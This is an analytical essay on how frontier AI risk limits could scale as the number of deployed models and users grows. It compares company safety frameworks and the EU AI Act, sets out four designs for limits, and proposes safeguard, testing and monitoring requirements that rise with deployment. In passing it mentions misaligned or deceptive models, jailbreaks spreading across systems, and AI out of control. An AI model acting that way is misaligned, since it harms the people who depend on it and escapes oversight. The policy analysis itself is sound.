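### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

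*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a major cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, at which a model needs more safeguards.

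Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend choosing a tolerable level of risk, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by capability. The NRC similarly uses core damage frequency as a simpler substitute for the risk to people living near a reactor.

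In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose defining tolerable risk as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept the probability of a described scenario instead. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a large language model (such as the one behind ChatGPT) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

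A 10% tolerance for each model allows much more total risk than a 10% tolerance for all models together. If each model may have a 10% chance of such an attack per year and the models are independent, the chance of at least one attack per year is 41% with five models and over 99% with 50. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems, so they presumably mean 10% for all models together.

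### What companies and the EU limit now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) comes closest to a limit that depends on use. It lists four "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model with some capacity for autonomy and deception could therefore cross this threshold because people use it more, without becoming more capable. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many users or agents count as heavy reliance, and none of the four thresholds includes a tolerable probability of harm.

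Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together. Anthropic (2026) wrote that these reports "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are words, which can't be divided by the number of models. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it.

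OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for the severity of harm, but not for its probability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company estimates the probability of several kinds of harm and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it describes those levels through tiers of capability. This leaves open whether one such incident a century would be too many, or only one a year. OpenAI considers a model's distribution when it chooses safeguards, but has no rule for how they should change as the number of users grows. The company was rewriting its main safety document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

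Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, "tracked" capability levels as well. The assessment ends with a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. The September 2025 version applied its cyber threshold to models that add expected harm "at severe scale", without specifying an amount of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

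The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is the same however many people use the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. This modelling could eventually produce the estimates needed to set a numerical limit.

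### Four ways to set a limit

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe. (This figure is invented for the example.) At first there are five models, each used 100 billion times a year. Later there are 50 models, each used as much as before. If the models fail independently, the regulator could choose among four designs:

| Design | Limit with 5 models | Limit with 50 models | Total risk allowed with 50 models |
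|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit per model | 1 in 50,000 per model-year | 1 in 50,000 per model-year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Limit per model, divided by the number of models | 1 in 50,000 per model-year | 1 in 500,000 per model-year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Limit per use that falls as use grows | 1 in 5 quadrillion uses | 1 in 50 quadrillion uses | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Yearly limit on the total, which the regulator shares out | 1 in 50,000 for each model | 1 in 100,000 for each of 5 large models, 1 in 900,000 for each of 45 small ones | 1 in 10,000 a year |

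**A fixed limit per model** is the easiest to plan for, because a developer knows it before training begins. But it allows ten times the total risk once there are ten times as many models. Some companies use an even looser standard, judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to that of existing AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth successor could be 6.7 times as risky as the original.

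**Dividing the limit by the number of models** keeps the total allowed risk constant, but it requires a definition of what counts as a model. A developer who releases two slightly different versions could claim two shares. If the number of developers grew from five to 50, the first five would also have to make their models ten times safer because of competitors whose entry they could neither predict nor prevent. Lundberg rejected limits that depend on an aircraft's sales partly for this reason.

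**A limit per use** gives widely used models a larger share of the permitted risk. It creates a different loophole, in which a developer raises its allowance by adding billions of harmless uses, such as automatic weather summaries. It also suits theft poorly, because the chance that someone steals a model hardly depends on how much it is used. A regulator who finds a constant total too strict could let the limit per use fall with the square root of use. Tenfold growth in use would then raise the total permitted risk to about 1 in 3,200 a year. Lundberg proposed a similar compromise for airlines.

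**A yearly limit on the total** is the best of the four in principle, because the regulator can give more dangerous kinds of model a separate share and keep some risk in reserve for newcomers. It can also account for flaws that several models have in common. Suppose one such flaw has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, however many models there are. That flaw uses up half the permitted total, and the 50 models must split the other half, leaving 1 in a million for each.

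This design also needs the most information. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar total risk budget for a single AI system, which developers divide among its data, hardware and models and then check continually. A budget for the whole industry would need an authority above the companies. Anthropic made a related point when it stopped promising to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It said that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that the one with the weakest safeguards could determine how fast the others move.

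### The case for tightening

More models mean more chances for something to go wrong, and EUROCONTROL's method of dividing a tolerated total by forecast activity works for any technology. Applying it to misuse is harder, because attackers can choose the least protected model. Going from five equally capable models to 50 makes it more likely that at least one has weak safeguards, but won't necessarily lead to ten times as many attacks. If each model independently has a 2% chance of a serious gap in its safeguards, the chance that at least one has such a gap rises from about 10% with five models to 64% with 50.

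Shared flaws strengthen the case for limiting total risk, but not for a stricter limit on each model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, expects that a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, may work on similar systems at several companies before any of them can respond. Companies may also share training data, cloud providers, software tools and tests. The 737 MAX and the imaginary fleet of identical reactors also have shared flaws, and for both, finding the flaw helps more than demanding a lower calculated rate. Authorities can ground an aircraft type or shut down a reactor, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

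The strongest argument for tightening is that some harm from AI may be irreversible. Over 50 years, a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 10,000 a year to about 0.5%. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise started from a tolerable total for the whole country. Aviation is a worse guide, because it became safer partly by investigating crashes, and a society may not get to learn from its first AI catastrophe. Mehta adds that central banks can rescue a failing financial system with money, but have no equivalent for an AI system out of control. If the harm is permanent, though, even a constant yearly risk accumulates, so this argument favours a very low or falling total risk.

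### The case against tightening

The most serious objection is that nobody can measure the rate. Even for cybercrime, which has better data than most AI risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, which is as large as the whole adjustment for going from five models to 50. Anterola, Ball and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

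Aviation planners could start from accident records, and nuclear analysts from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and Touzet and colleagues point out that developers don't assemble a model from parts whose behaviour they understand individually. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 experts that left open questions about the structure of risk models, the evidence for them and how to validate them. Koessler and colleagues worry that a numerical limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Tightening the limit tenfold would strengthen that incentive, as very strict core damage targets may do in Japan.

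**Small and large developers.** If a safety analysis costs $10 million, a developer with 500 million users pays two cents per user, and one with 100,000 users pays $100. Mehta fears that only large companies could afford to comply, and would reserve the strictest requirements for companies whose failure would affect the whole sector. Lundberg's warning about small fleets also applies to AI, since many small developers with relaxed limits could together cause more accidents than one large developer with a strict limit. A four-seat aircraft can kill only a limited number of people, but a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's. Exemptions should therefore depend on the model's capability as well as the developer's size.

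**Capability may matter more than use.** Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though it had less computing power than later models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first models to finish the whole attack. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. By August, OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical level for cyber capabilities.

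A billion extra users of GPT-4o would have added almost nothing to the risk of such an attack. This resembles nuclear power, where the design of a reactor can matter more than the number of reactors. But a reactor doesn't gain abilities during its service life, while the same AI model can do more if someone gives it more computing. And capability and use multiply each other. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each type of attack as

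attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Doubling the number of attempts to cause harm with a model doubles the expected harm if the chance of success is well above zero, but makes no difference if the chance is zero. This is a good reason to tighten limits as use grows only for models above a capability threshold.

**New models may replace riskier ones.** Suppose five equally risky old models already use up the permitted total risk, and a developer wants to release one that is ten times safer. The new model adds 2% to the total if all the old ones stay in service, but if it replaces one of them, the total falls by 18%. A rule that only counts models does not capture this difference. The same applies to reactors, though they run for decades and developers often replace an AI model within a year or so. Another difference is that new aircraft and reactors are usually safer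 than old ones, while a new AI model may be better behaved and still more dangerous because it can do more.

### Safeguards that grow with deployment

A regulator could apply the constant-total rule to successful attempts at serious misuse, which are easier to measure than catastrophes. Suppose a model's safeguards let through one in 100 attempts, and the number of attempts grows tenfold. To keep the number of successes constant, the safeguards must let through only one in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied test attacks without a success would support the claim that they meet this limit. Supporting a catastrophe limit of 1 in 500,000 per model-year in the same way would take 1.5 million model-years without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years with 50 models.

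The test result would still be weaker evidence than calculated, because real attackers learn from failed attempts and one working jailbreak can spread to thousands of people. But testers could at least repeat the test every few months, and they would have to run more tests as deployment grew.

Monitoring could follow the same rule. If staff had to examine a fixed share of flagged records and Anthropic ran ten times as many agents, they would have to check about 500 records a week instead of 50. Campos and colleagues describe a general form for such rules: when a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, or development stops until it does. They intend the measure of risk to be a model's test scores, but the number of agents or users would work as well.

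Mehta proposes a more ambitious version for the AI systems that companies use internally. Regulators require banks to hold more capital when their assets are riskier, and he would similarly require stronger safeguards for models with a higher score for

training compute × autonomy × reach.

Reach is the share of users and other systems that a model could affect if it went wrong, relative to the most widely deployed model. If a model's reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its score rises fivefold, and the company may have to isolate it from networks, restrict its tools, slow its deployment or pay for more independent audits. Since the requirements rise gradually, a company gains little by staying just below a fixed threshold.

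A score based on a model's reach relative to other models would rise if that model spread faster than the rest, but would stay the same if every model doubled its reach. Mehta would add a requirement that tightens when the industry's combined score rises quickly and relaxes when it rises slowly. That requirement could relax while total risk was still growing, whereas a rule that held total risk constant would tighten. A regulator could fix this by measuring reach in absolute numbers, such as agent-hours. Mehta accepts that untested scores could give false assurance, and wants to try them in exercises first.

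Another option is to limit who can use a dangerous capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that existing thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve, but hardly address who may obtain the new capability. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the developer of a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year with public access. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and nobody has shown that any existing system of restricted access achieves such a reduction.

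All of these measures require the developer to keep control of the model. The developer of an open model can therefore adjust for scale only before release, using a forecast of how widely people might eventually use it.
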